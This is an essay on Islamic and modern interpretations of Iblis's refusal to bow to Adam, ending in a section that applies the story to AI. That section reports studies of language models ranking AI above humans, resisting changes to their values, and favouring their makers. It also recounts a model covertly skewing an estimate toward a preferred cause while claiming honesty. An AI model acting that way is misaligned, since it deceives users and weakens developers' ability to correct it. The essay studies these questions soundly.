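When Rumi speaks about Iblis in his own voice, he is much less generous. In the sixth book he says that Iblis had knowledge but no love of religion, and so saw only a shape of clay in Adam. In the fourth he says that cleverness comes from Iblis and love from Adam. Rumi thus flatly rejects the defence that Iblis refused to bow because he loved God. In his account, Iblis could not see what was in Adam because he did not love.

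Rumi's version of the saying about analogy comes after a comic story in the first book. A deaf man has to visit a sick neighbour and plans his half of the conversation. He expects the neighbour to say that he is better, and he will then thank God. The neighbour says that he is dying, and the deaf man thanks God. He asks what the neighbour has been taking. The neighbour answers "poison", and the deaf man, who hears nothing, wishes him good health from it. Rumi says that Iblis was the first to use such "paltry analogies" in front of the lights of God. Iblis judged the branch by its root, himself by fire and Adam by earth. God answers that descent counts for nothing and that only piety gives a person rank. Rumi's examples are Abu Jahl's son, who became a believer, and Noah's son, who did not.

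Rumi's story of the deaf man improves on the jurists' complaint about analogy. The man's reasoning is sensible, since sick people often do say they feel better, but he goes wrong by using it in place of listening to someone who is speaking to him. Rumi accepts analogy in some cases. He says that a traveller may infer the direction of Mecca at night or under cloud, but not when the sun is up and the Kaaba is in front of him. This is close to al-Shafi'i's rule that analogy is only for cases without a text.

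Rumi's most careful criticism, also in the first book, concerns what Iblis said afterwards. Iblis told God, "You led me astray," and so hid his own part in the act. Adam said, "We have wronged ourselves." Rumi says that Adam also knew God had a part in his sin, but left this out from courtesy (*adab*). After Adam repents, God asks why he did not mention that God Himself had created and decreed the sin. Adam says that he was afraid to be discourteous, and God replies that He has been courteous to Adam in return.

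Rumi uses an example of two trembling hands to answer the objection that Adam's confession was a polite fiction and that Iblis suffered for telling the truth. One hand shakes because its owner has palsy, and the other because someone is shaking it on purpose. God creates both movements, but a person can regret only the deliberate one. Regret is therefore a sign that the act was one's own, even though God created it. On Rumi's view, Adam and Iblis each stated half of the truth, and Adam chose the half he could do something about. The example gives a reason to think that Iblis's plea was incomplete even if God had decreed everything, but it does not explain how God's decree and a creature's choice are compatible.

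### Whose side Rumi took

Awn's study of Iblis in Sufism takes Iblis's possible redemption as seriously as his sin, and Bodman, who relies on it heavily, reads the Mu'awiya story with the same sympathy. Bodman thinks the language and length of the first speech show Rumi's feeling for Iblis. Demircan, in *The Story of Muawiyah and Iblis in Mathnawi* (2007), reads the story as a straightforward victory for the believer. In his reading, Mu'awiya is a mature Muslim with the insight to defeat Satan's trick, and he rejects all of Satan's claims until Satan has to confess. Demircan also notes that Shi'is and Kharijites condemned Mu'awiya harshly and even questioned whether he was a Muslim, while Sunnis respected him as a companion of Muhammad. Rumi goes beyond the usual Sunni respect and makes him almost a saint.

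Demircan's reading is closer to Rumi's view of Iblis. Rumi's criticisms in his own voice agree with the confession, and the praise occurs only in speeches by a character he has introduced as a deceiver. But Bodman is right that the speeches are more than a deception. Rumi himself taught that God's mercy comes before His anger and that people should look for the enemy in their own souls, and he would hardly have written those lines so well if he had thought them false. Mu'awiya also says that they are true, but that Iblis has no share in them.

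## Iqbal, al-Azm and the modern retellings

Muhammad Iqbal (1877–1938), a poet and philosopher from Punjab, regarded Rumi as his master. Rumi had written eloquent speeches in which Iblis professes his love for God, but Iqbal wrote one in which Iblis describes his own achievements.

### Iqbal's restless Iblis

The speech comes from *Payam-i-Mashriq* ("A Message from the East", 1923), a book of Persian poems that Iqbal wrote in reply to Goethe's *West-Eastern Divan*. In the English version that Bodman quotes, Iblis says he is "no creature of mere light" and so has no reason to bow. In the Qur'an he looks down on Adam, but here he also looks down on the angels. After the usual mention of fire and dust, he makes the new claim that God made the bodies of the stars but he is "their motive force", and that God gives the body its soul but he stirs the soul into action. He adds that Adam began life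 in God's lap but will grow old in Iblis's care.

This Iblis ranks himself by what he does as well as by what he is made of, which is a better argument than the one from fire. But by calling himself "life's primal source", he claims a share in God's work, so he can hardly also claim that he was protecting God's unity when he refused to bow.

Bodman reads the poem as an attack on Western materialism. He takes Iblis to stand for curiosity, industry and art, which draw people away from God until they are ruled by the world they think they have conquered. This reading explains the warning, but the rest of the sequence is more favourable to human ambition. Iblis goes on to tempt Adam by telling him that longing and effort are better than the repose of paradise, a view very close to Iqbal's own. On the Day of Judgment, Adam asks God to forgive him for falling under the spell, but pleads that nobody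 can tame the world without falling under it first. In the last line, the fire-born demon finally bows to Adam, who was made from dust.

Iblis appears again in the *Javid Nama* (1932), in which Iqbal travels through the heavens with Rumi as his guide. In the sphere of Jupiter, al-Hallaj advises him to learn tawhid from Iblis, the same advice Ahmad al-Ghazali had given his listeners in Baghdad. Iblis then arrives, old and melancholy, and says that his "no" to God hid a "yes". He complains that human beings give in to him so easily that he takes no pleasure in winning, and he begs God for an opponent who can break his neck.

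Iqbal thought that a self grows strong only by struggling against something. He admired Iblis for his energy and for giving Adam something to struggle against, but he distrusted energy and intellect without love, so he advised fighting Iblis rather than copying him. None of this justifies Iblis's refusal to bow, since one can value a strong opponent without thinking he is right.

### Al-Azm's argument

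Sadiq Jalal al-Azm (1934–2016), a Syrian philosopher who taught at the American University of Beirut until 1968, did not believe that Iblis existed. His *Critique of Religious Thought* was published in Beirut in 1969, two years after Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. According to Chalala and Teague's *40 Year-Old Classic Remains Influential* (2010), he blamed the defeat partly on governments that had combined mild socialism with old religious ideas they were afraid to challenge.

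Al-Azm was impatient with Muslim writers who claimed that Islam and science agree. Lelong (1972), in *Pensée religieuse et culture moderne chez Sadiq Jalal al-Azm*, reports that he asked them whether the story of Adam, the angels and Satan was a legend, yes or no. His own answer was yes, and he wrote about Iblis as a character in a myth.

Al-Azm's essay on Iblis, available in English as *The Tragedy of Satan (Iblis)* (2025), begins with his view that Judaism, Christianity and Islam express the human relationship to God through feelings of love for God, fear of His punishment and hatred of His enemy. He adds that people have credited this enemy with so much intelligence and miraculous power that he now ranks next to God. Al-Azm then asks what follows from the story if one accepts its premises.

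Qutb (2022), in *The Tragedy of Iblis according to Sadiq Jalal al-Azm*, quotes much of the essay in order to refute it. Ahmad Qutb teaches at al-Azhar University in Cairo, one of the main centres of Sunni learning. From his quotations, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Iblis has an absolute duty to worship God alone.
2. God orders him to bow to Adam, which is a particular act of obedience.
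3. By bowing to Adam, Iblis would break the absolute duty.
4. He therefore cannot satisfy both demands, and he chooses the absolute one.
5. God could have prevented the refusal but did not, so it agreed with God's will even though it broke His command.
6. Iblis therefore deserves something better than a curse.

Al-Azm pictures Iblis between two millstones, God's will and God's command. For support he quotes al-Hallaj's scene on Mount Sinai and Ibn Ghanim, whose Iblis says he could want only what God wanted.

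The image of the millstones combines two different problems. The first four steps describe a conflict between two of God's commands to Iblis, while the fifth describes the difference between what God commanded him to do and what God allowed to happen. Al-Azm equates God's will with the absolute duty, but in his own account God also wills the idolatry that He does not prevent.

Al-Azm also defends Iblis's argument that he was better than Adam because he was made from fire and Adam from clay, which most of Iblis's other admirers found embarrassing. He says Iblis was recalling a fact about creation more than boasting. In his view, God made some natures nobler than others and placed fire above clay, so the order to bow went against God's own arrangement. Al-Azm adds that Iblis, who preached to the angels and spent his time praising God, had good reason not to bow to a creature whose descendants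 would shed blood.

This is a clever attempt to turn the boast into another case of God contradicting Himself, but an arrangement of materials is not an instruction about who should honour whom. An article from Mansoura University in Egypt, *The Tragedy of Iblis in the Thought of Dr Sadiq Jalal al-Azm*, replies that Iblis cannot take credit for fire's good qualities because God gave them to it. Qutb cites a neater reply from Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, who thought fire better than clay but denied that this made Iblis better than Adam, since fire produces ashes and clay produces fruit trees, which everyone prefers. The angels had also foreseen the bloodshed, but they still bowed.

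### Abraham and Antigone

In surah 37, Abraham sees in a dream that he is sacrificing his son. He tells the boy, who answers that his father should do as God commands. Abraham lays him face down, and God calls out that Abraham has already fulfilled the vision and ransoms the boy with another sacrifice (37:102-107). Al-Azm approached the story through *Fear and Trembling* (1843), in which the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard argues that Abraham, in obeying God, was about to do something that ethics forbids. Al-Azm thought Iblis faced a similar test, in which an order from God conflicted with a serious duty.

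He also compared Iblis with the heroes of Greek tragedy, especially Sophocles' Antigone. King Creon forbids anyone to bury her brother, who fought against the city. She buries him anyway, saying that the gods require it, and Creon condemns her to death.

| | The standing duty | The order | The response | The outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham | A father must protect his son | God tells him to sacrifice the boy | He starts to obey | God releases him and rewards him |
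| Antigone | The gods require her to bury her brother | The king forbids it | She disobeys | The king condemns her to death |
| Iblis, according to al-Azm | He must worship God alone | God tells him to bow to Adam | He disobeys | God curses him, though al-Azm expects a pardon |

Iblis behaves like Antigone, but he is in Abraham's position. Antigone has two masters and obeys the higher one, while Iblis and Abraham each have only one. Qutb objects to the comparison with Abraham because Abraham obeyed and Iblis did not, so nobody should expect their stories to end the same way. This is correct, and the objection can be taken further. To do what Abraham did, Iblis would have had to start bowing, even though he feared it was idolatry, and trust God to stop him if it was. Instead, he kept his standing duty and refused the order, which is the course Abraham rejected.

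Kierkegaard would not have grouped Abraham with Antigone either. In *Fear and Trembling*, a tragic hero gives up one duty for a higher one and can explain this to other people, who understand and weep for him. Abraham has no such explanation, so he cannot make anyone understand him. By this test, Iblis is a tragic hero at best, because he repeatedly explains himself.

Al-Azm used the comparison to argue that Iblis's story should end happily. He reasoned that God gave Abraham his son back and compensated Job for his suffering, so the logic of religion does not allow a faithful servant to suffer for ever. He quoted two sayings that Islamic tradition attributes to God: that whoever affirms God's unity is safe from His punishment, and that a believer who patiently bears a trial rises from it as free of sin as a newborn child. He concluded that God would one day take Iblis back into paradise,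 and that people should stop cursing Iblis and pray for his forgiveness.

Al-Azm can hardly have meant Iblis's pardon literally, since he did not believe in paradise. It makes more sense as a challenge to believers, who have to give up either the idea that God rewards every faithful servant or the traditional view of Iblis. He warned his audience that the pardon would force them to rethink many of their inherited beliefs about this world and the next. It also means that Iblis's story is a real tragedy only for someone who, like al-Azm, stands outside the religion.

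Qutb replies that the first saying has a weak chain of transmitters. He argues that the second is about troubles people have not brought on themselves, such as illness, and that a thief who sits patiently in prison earns no reward for it. The thief is a good example if Iblis was guilty, but al-Azm denies that he was.

### The trial and the critics

The Lebanese authorities banned the book and prosecuted al-Azm. According to Lelong, the charges were inciting unrest between religious communities and defaming religion. Chalala and Teague call the incitement charge dubious because al-Azm was just as hard on Christians. Another chapter mocks the Arab press for believing reports that the Virgin Mary had appeared at a church in Egypt. But Lebanon divides power by religion, so offending both Muslims and Christians may have made the authorities more nervous.

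Al-Azm spent two weeks in prison, and the court found him not guilty. Chalala and Teague say the government could not substantiate its case, while Qutb says the court accepted that al-Azm had relied on Muslim scholars. Both accounts may be true. If Qutb is right, al-Azm's reliance on al-Hallaj may have helped his defence. Lelong wrote in 1972 that al-Azm had been forced to leave Lebanon. Chalala and Teague add that he went to Amman to teach, found himself on the Jordanian monarchy's blacklist and returned to Beirut. When asked in 2008 whether he would revise the book, he said it was a document of its period and he would leave it alone.

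Al-Azm defends Iblis after announcing that he does not believe in him. The article from Mansoura objects to this, but the two positions are consistent, just as most people who argue about whether Antigone was right do not think she ever lived.

Qutb's better objection is that al-Azm says Iblis had to make a fateful choice between two duties, but also quotes Sufi speeches in which Iblis has no choice. A defender could reply that Greek tragedy often combines choice and fate, since Oedipus makes his own decisions and still fulfils the oracle. That describes how the story feels, but it fails as a defence because Iblis deserves no credit for refusing to bow if he could not have bowed.

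Qutb believes that God creates every act and the creature "acquires" it, a standard Ash'ari doctrine that al-Azm had ridiculed. He suggests that al-Azm could have turned to the Mu'tazili view that creatures produce their own acts, which was the view preferred by Muhammad Hasan Al Yasin, a Shi'i scholar who also wrote a reply to al-Azm's book. (Twowaj (2018) studies that reply in *Criticizing the Religious Thought for Sadiqh Jalal El-Adhim*.) As evidence that Iblis was free, Qutb cites how easily Iblis argues with God in the Qur'an. This shows that God let Iblis speak, but not that Iblis was free to bow, since a person can protest freely about something he could not help doing.

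Massimo Campanini, an Italian historian of Islamic thought, raised a different objection in *The Tragedy of the Devil* (2016). He says that al-Azm turned Iblis's revolt into a symbol of human revolt against religious despotism. But in the Qur'an, he points out, the rebel is not a human being, and God has just given the human being the highest place. In the Sufi tradition, Iblis refuses out of love for God, which keeps the story within Islam.

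Campanini is right about the Sufis, and his description fits the book's overall purpose, but it fits the essay less well. The Iblis that al-Azm wants to rehabilitate is a devoted angel who carries out God's will in every detail, which makes him a poor symbol of revolution.

### If the bow was only a greeting

Qutb mainly replies, as the early commentators did, that the bow was a greeting. He adds that al-Azm was not the first modern writer to miss this. The Egyptian critic al-Aqqad had already reported that an Italian writer, apparently Giovanni Papini, was surprised to find such an order in a book so strict about idolatry. Qutb excuses the Italian, who might not have known that the Arabic word for bowing has more than one sense, but not al-Azm, who was an Arab. Al-Hallaj's Iblis had made the same complaint a thousand years earlier.

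If the bow was a greeting, the third step of al-Azm's argument is false, and Iblis had no dilemma.

Al-Azm could answer that the commentators interpreted the bow as harmless because they needed it to be. If it was worship, he is right that Iblis could not satisfy both demands, because no Muslim thinks that God could make an exception to tawhid. With ordinary rules, a particular order usually overrides a general one from the same person. A boy told never to open the door to strangers shows no special loyalty by leaving the plumber outside after his mother phones to say he should let him in. If the bow was worship, then, the difficulty is why God gave an order that conflicted with tawhid. Qutb says that al-Azm was willing to blame God and attributed guile and mockery to Him. A believer can more easily conclude, as the commentators did, that God had not asked for worship.

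Iblis may also have honestly mistaken a greeting for worship. His dilemma would then have existed only in his own mind. He would resemble Oedipus, who kills a stranger without knowing that the man is his father, more than Antigone, who fully understands her situation. Al-Azm mentions Oedipus among his examples. But unlike Oedipus, who had nobody at hand to tell him the truth, Iblis was talking to the one who had given the order and could have asked what the bow meant.

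The fifth step still holds if the bow was a greeting, because God could command a greeting and let Iblis refuse it, just as He could with an act of worship. But the step gives Iblis no reason to refuse. It only raises the older question of whether God may justly punish something He chose not to prevent.

### Three Egyptian versions

Unlike al-Azm, who could only reinterpret the story, novelists could change it. In Naguib Mahfouz's *Children of Gebelaawi* (1959), which Bodman summarizes, God is a rich patriarch in a Cairo neighbourhood. Gebelaawi announces that his youngest son, Adham, will manage the family estate. Idrees, the eldest, had expected the job, and objects that Adham is the son of a black slave. Gebelaawi answers that Adham knows most of the tenants by name, much as Adam knew the names in surah 2. He insists that he owes nobody an explanation. Idrees calls him a bully and promises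 to become a bandit like his father.

Bodman's view that Idrees rejects an unaccountable God describes only half of what happens. Idrees asks a fair question, whether a father may hand out authority as he likes, but he asks it only after losing, and his own case rests on his age and on who his brother's mother is. Gebelaawi's reason is a good one for choosing an estate manager, but his refusal to discuss it makes Idrees sound more reasonable than he is. Conservative Muslims protested as soon as the novel appeared, and in 1994 extremists stabbed Mahfouz.

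Al-Azm cited Tawfiq al-Hakim's short story "The Martyr" to show what a pardon for Iblis would involve. In the story, Iblis goes to the Vatican at Christmas because he wants to repent. The Pope turns him away because the Church's teaching depends on the existence of evil, and the Grand Rabbi and the head of al-Azhar also refuse him. Gabriel then comes down and tells Iblis that he is too early, that mercy must not upset the order of creation, and that he must do his duty without rebelling. Iblis replies that he loves God and does not want to revolt, and he goes back to being hated.

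Al-Hakim reverses the situation in the Qur'an by having Iblis ask to submit and heaven order him to carry on as the enemy. Iblis obeys, which makes him a much better servant than al-Azm's Iblis, because he follows an order he has heard rather than guessing at a hidden will. Gabriel explains to him why the world needs a devil, but not why it has to be him.

Nawal El Saadawi's *The Innocence of the Devil* is set in an asylum. The patients include God, a young man nicknamed Eblis, and Ganat, whom society has judged insane because she will not submit to its men. God is quiet and thoughtful inside the asylum, but the outside world imagines Him shouting orders with rows of medals on His chest. Before she dies, Ganat writes to Eblis that he was the only one of the slaves who refused to kneel. Eblis dies trying to follow her coffin. When God finds the body, He asks for forgiveness and says that the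 court acquitted Him and made Eblis the scapegoat.

Bodman takes the novel to mean that society gives unjust orders in God's name, against God's own demand for justice. If so, El Saadawi has removed the hardest part of the problem, which is that Iblis heard the order from God Himself. Ganat and Eblis refuse orders that came from other people, and God agrees with them once He is allowed to speak. Like Antigone's, their position is much easier to defend than that of the Qur'anic Iblis.

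## The story in writing about artificial intelligence

Human beings have Adam's role in the Qur'an's story, but because they make artificial intelligence (AI), a writer who applies the story to AI can cast them as God instead. Some writers cast them as Iblis. Most of this writing concerns language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Companies then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

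### Iblis as an AI sceptic

*What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a comic dialogue by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, turns Iblis into an AI sceptic. It is written as a podcast in which Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers in real life, hosts God and Iblis. God has created human beings and is thrilled with their results in mathematics. Iblis concedes that they can get the right answers "in controlled situations", but denies that they understand what they are doing.

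Iblis bases his case on conversations with humans. One man can solve a problem he met at school but not an unfamiliar one that needs the same method. God blames a working memory of only about seven items, and says that humans do better with a scratchpad. Another man gets a trick question about bricks wrong, and Iblis concludes that the man is matching words without any picture of the world. Iblis also finds that people are far more likely to do something harmful if an authority figure tells them to. He calls this a jailbreak, the term for a prompt that gets round a language model's safety training. He declares that scaling up the chimpanzee brain has failed, and accuses God of hyping humans for money.

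The joke works because its human readers know that humans understand things. Most of Iblis's examples are real human weaknesses, but his conclusion is false. Sceptics therefore can't prove that language models lack understanding just by collecting similar mistakes. The models may still lack it, because a person and a program may fail the same puzzle for different reasons.

Alexander leaves out much of the Qur'anic story. God gives no order to bow, nobody mentions Adam, and Iblis never brings up fire. God describes humans as made in His image, a phrase that does not appear in the Qur'an, and the host advertises His book, the Bible. Iblis looks down on humans for their test results, which anyone can check, and hardly mentions what they are made of. This makes him more like the angels of surah 2, who predicted that humans would behave badly. But God still faults his character, because he keeps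 "testing, poking, prodding, until something snaps" and then wants to throw the humans away.

Alexander's God also tells Iblis that critics like him are needed "to keep people like Me honest", though the God of the Qur'an needs no such help. Alexander's God stands for the AI companies. Because they sell what they make, a sensible person might well share Iblis's suspicion of their motives, which is much more reasonable than suspicion of God's.

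### Fire in the makers and the machines

*The Fire of AI*, an essay in *Critical Muslim*, is more concerned about the pride of the people who build AI. It describes AI as a new form of the fire that tempted Iblis, one that now tempts its makers to believe they too can create life. It likens Silicon Valley scientists' talk of synthetic consciousness to Iblis's boast. The remedy it proposes is *adab*, which here means knowing one's proper place in relation to God and creation. Rumi used the same word for the courtesy with which Adam took the blame for his sin.

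The essay compares more than one party to Iblis, though. It also attributes his confidence to the machines, which announce "I am better than you", and it casts their users as Iblis when they say that the machine knows better.

The comparison with users seems backwards, because Iblis ranked himself above Adam, while someone who says that the machine knows better ranks it above himself. That is closer to bowing to something that does not deserve it. The author worries about this too, describing people bowing before glowing screens and quoting a Malaysian imam's half-joking remark that the algorithm has become the new *qibla*, the direction in which Muslims pray. Some commentators thought Adam was a *qibla* for the angels, but God had appointed him, whereas nobody has appointed the algorithm. Users who worry about this would do better to imitate al-Hallaj's Iblis, who refused to bow to anything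 but God, than to avoid his example.

The comparison with machines has a different problem. The author writes that they "execute commands, but they cannot repent." The second half contrasts them well with Adam, but the first half makes them a poor match for Iblis, who was expelled for disobeying a command. By the end, the author places the dangerous fire in the human heart. This is the most consistent of the essay's comparisons with Iblis, and it makes the essay more a warning about people than a theory of AI.

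Katherine Dee's article *What Islam can teach us about AI* (*Spectator*, November 2025) compares AI with the jinn in general and does not mention Iblis. She retells the story of the jinn who worked for King Solomon. He died leaning on his staff, and they went on working because they thought he was watching, until a termite ate through the staff and his body fell. Dee concludes that AI is fast but limited in what it perceives, and may be most dangerous when human authority weakens. The jinn's failing is also quite unlike Iblis's, because they obeyed in the belief that someone was supervising them, whereas he refused while God was speaking to him. A developer would probably find an AI that behaved like the jinn harder to deal with than one that behaved like Iblis, since it would look obedient the whole time.

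Other Muslim writing on AI has other aims. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Islamic law for guidance on developing and using AI responsibly. A post on a personal blog, *The Devil and The Artificial Super Intelligence ASI* (2026), moves directly from the prospect of a superintelligent "digital god" to the story of Iblis, a righteous jinn whose status God had raised. A machine that people treated as a god would threaten tawhid whether or not it was proud.

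Comparing AI to Iblis, with human makers giving the orders, implies that AI systems rank themselves above people and that they resist orders that conflict with their own principles. Researchers can test both claims. Those who have run such tests were studying AI safety, and the comparison with Iblis is not part of their work.

### Whether language models rank AI above people

The best-known evidence on rank is from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders and asked repeatedly, because a model's answer can change with the wording or the order.

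From the choices they calculated a score, or utility, for each outcome. They treated each utility as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of a model choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ turns the gap between the two averages into the probability that the model chooses x over y. The probability is 50% when the averages are equal and rises towards 100% as x's average increases relative to y's. When these scores predict a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent, meaning they fit a single ranking. The fit improved with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x above y, y above z and z above x.

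To compare people, the researchers varied the quantities. They fitted a curve for each good, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of units, and then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given number of another. As an invented example, suppose a is 1 for both goods and b is 2.3 higher for the second. One unit of the second is then worth about ten of the first, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

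Measured this way, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. Mazeika and colleagues call this selfish. This ranking is the nearest thing in these studies to Iblis's "I am better than him", but GPT-4o did not state it. The researchers inferred it from many choices, and they note that the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

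Critics have questioned whether the forced choices measure values at all. The question describes the two options as "observations about the state of the world", which are odd things to have a preference between. When one critic reworded it, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. When another test allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o consistently valued human lives equally. These checks concern nationality and religion, but the finding about AI and humans comes from the same kind of forced choice, so the same doubt applies.

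Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim that the preferences are coherent. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer that outcome when it is improved. They wrote seven versions of 100 of the original statements, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with the same 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one, so a single dip from 50% to 48% counted as a failure. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models were as follows.

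| Model | Comparisons passed without reasoning | Comparisons passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, but the models fail it too often for anyone to say confidently that they have a settled scale of values. The largest model also did worse than the mid-sized one, which goes against the idea that coherence grows with size. Ajayi and colleagues left out the statements about legal rights for AIs because such rights don't come in degrees, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether models put AI first.

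The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the forced-choice method to 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The models choose between prominent people, between companies and between countries, but never between an AI and a human. The Center also turned off the models' reasoning, which made models' choices less coherent in Ajayi and colleagues' test.

How a model ranks outcomes might not affect what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, then entered them in a writing competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. Entries written for a preferred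 outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect better work, since entries written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Here too, the outcomes did not include a choice between AI and people.

The models wrote somewhat worse when their success would fund something generally harmful, so values had some effect on their work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found clearer effects in what models tell people. They asked models how likely the AI boom is to collapse and mentioned a possible investment. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. In another test, programming agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different ones. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as an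 older Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. The weaker effect on writing and the clearer effect on judgments are compatible if a model's values bias its judgments more than they make it work harder for a reward.

Several other studies find that models favour themselves or AI in some way:

- In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models in one set of tests picked the option aligned with themselves 65.6% of the time, and an instruction to be neutral made little difference.
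- In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between texts by people and texts by AI. They preferred the AI's texts more often than human judges did. The human judges were a useful check, because the AI's texts might simply have been better, but the models were of the GPT-4 generation or older.
- Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, changed only the title of a job to one related to AI, and the salary that models predicted for it rose by about 10%.

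None of these preferences amounts to valuing AI above people. A model can overrate AI jobs because it learned from enthusiastic articles about them, and the people in those jobs are human. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to delegate decisions to either a human expert or an algorithm, and found that the models didn't consistently favour either. Models do often seem to favour their own company, their own kind of text and AI as a subject, but the claim that they value an AI's wellbeing above a person's still depends mostly on results from GPT-4o and a questionable way of posing the question.

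### Corrigibility and the developers' rules

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist when the people responsible for it try to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Corrigibility is narrower than obedience, so a corrigible system may refuse to write a threatening letter, as long as it doesn't interfere if its developers then decide to change it.

Mazeika and colleagues measured one part of this, willingness to have one's values changed. They took pairs of outcomes in which a model preferred the first and described a future in which it would prefer the second. They then tested whether models disliked these reversals more when the original preference was stronger. Larger models did, so they scored as less corrigible. The researchers say this does not show that the models resist being changed. A person may hate the thought of losing a deep conviction and still agree that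 others should be able to overrule him.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude. Betley and colleagues describe it as covering both Claude's relationship to Anthropic and its pursuit of moral values. The January 2026 version allows Claude to disagree with anyone, including Anthropic. Claude may raise concerns, suggest an alternative, ask for confirmation or decline to take part, much like a conscientious objector. But it should not lie, sabotage the work, secretly do it badly, escape from its developers' control or resist shutdown and retraining. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect. A model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them.

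The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then those from users. The model should refuse what the higher rules forbid, and should do so openly instead of handing over deliberately poor work. It must not adopt goals of its own, such as preserving itself or avoiding shutdown. Anthropic's explanation relies more on judgment and OpenAI's more on the order of authority, but both companies allow a model to refuse an instruction openly and forbid it from secretly undermining the people who gave it.

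Iblis never pretended to obey, but AI models do not always refuse so openly. Betley and colleagues asked several models to estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes as accurately as possible, and added that the answer would decide whether some money went to a good cause or a bad one. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was under 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 48, then 41, then 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest best answer. The user wanted accuracy, but the model's values favoured the good cause. It could have objected to the bet, or answered and let the user decide what to do with the money, but instead it appeared to obey.

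### Iblis's conduct by the same rules

A reader can compare each stage of Iblis's conduct in the Qur'an with the rules in the two companies' documents, though neither company wrote its document with him in mind.

| What Iblis does | How the developers' rules would treat it in a model |
|---|---|
| He openly refuses to bow | Acceptable if the order is seriously wrong |
| He argues that fire is better than clay | Acceptable to say, but a claim to higher rank would not justify the refusal |
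| He blames God for leading him astray | Acceptable, and useful if training really has given the model a fault |
| He asks for respite, and God grants it | Acceptable to ask, but the model may not arrange its own delay |
| He vows to mislead human beings | Forbidden as deception and sabotage |

The refusal that made Iblis notorious is one of the less serious items in the table, because he refuses openly, in front of God. He also asks for more time instead of trying to steal it. By these rules his worst offence is what he plans to do with the respite, though he announces the plan in advance, which an overseer could not expect a hostile AI to do. But he never asks what the order means, and both companies want a model in doubt to raise the problem before it decides.

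Al-Hallaj's Iblis has a stronger case for refusing, because he thinks God has given him two conflicting orders. OpenAI's ranking of sources does not help him, since both orders come from the same authority. Under the Model Spec's usual rule, the later instruction replaces the earlier one. The exception would be a principle that no instruction can override, such as tawhid. So Iblis could refuse, but only if he was right that the bow was worship. The rules cover how to refuse, but they do not settle whether the bow was worship, which the commentators also argued over.

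This Iblis takes his punishment as proof that he was right, which is another fault from the standpoint of corrigibility. A model that treated each correction as a test of its loyalty would be just as hard to correct, even if it never interfered with its off switch.

### Where the comparison fails

The commentators could trust that an order from God was not idolatrous, so an angel could safely obey every order. A language model can't trust its users in the same way, which makes always obeying dangerous. Most of its instructions come from strangers who did not make it, and its developers can give bad orders too. If someone tells a model to help defraud a pensioner, the order probably means what it appears to mean.

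*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on this. The researchers trained some models towards beliefs and principles that would help the models flourish, if models can flourish at all, and others towards those that lower the danger to humanity. They found a substantial trade-off between the two aims, and found that models built to be subordinate to human authority were easier for people to misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to avoid this problem with models that can refuse a bad request but will still accept correction. Whether training can reliably produce that combination is a separate question from whether it is a good rule.

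In the dialogue that Baqli preserved, Iblis gets his principle directly from God, who tells him to worship nothing else. A model gets its principles from training, where its developers may accidentally reward the wrong thing. When Iblis says that God led him astray, theologians have to explain how a perfect being could do that. If a model made the same complaint about its developers, it might be accurately reporting a mistake. A model therefore should not trust a principle merely because it feels certain about it, since faulty training could have produced the certainty too. But the willingness to accept correction also comes from training, so developers have to keep checking that it is there.

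The theologians' distinction between command and will also changes when it is applied to AI. Human developers often want a model to do something, tell it to, and fail to get it. They resemble the God of the Mu'tazila, who wanted Iblis to bow, except that they did not mean to leave the model able to refuse. The appeal to a hidden will is also less far-fetched with people, because users leave a lot unsaid and a good assistant has to work out what they want. If it isn't sure, it can usually ask them, and then it has no good reason to guess.

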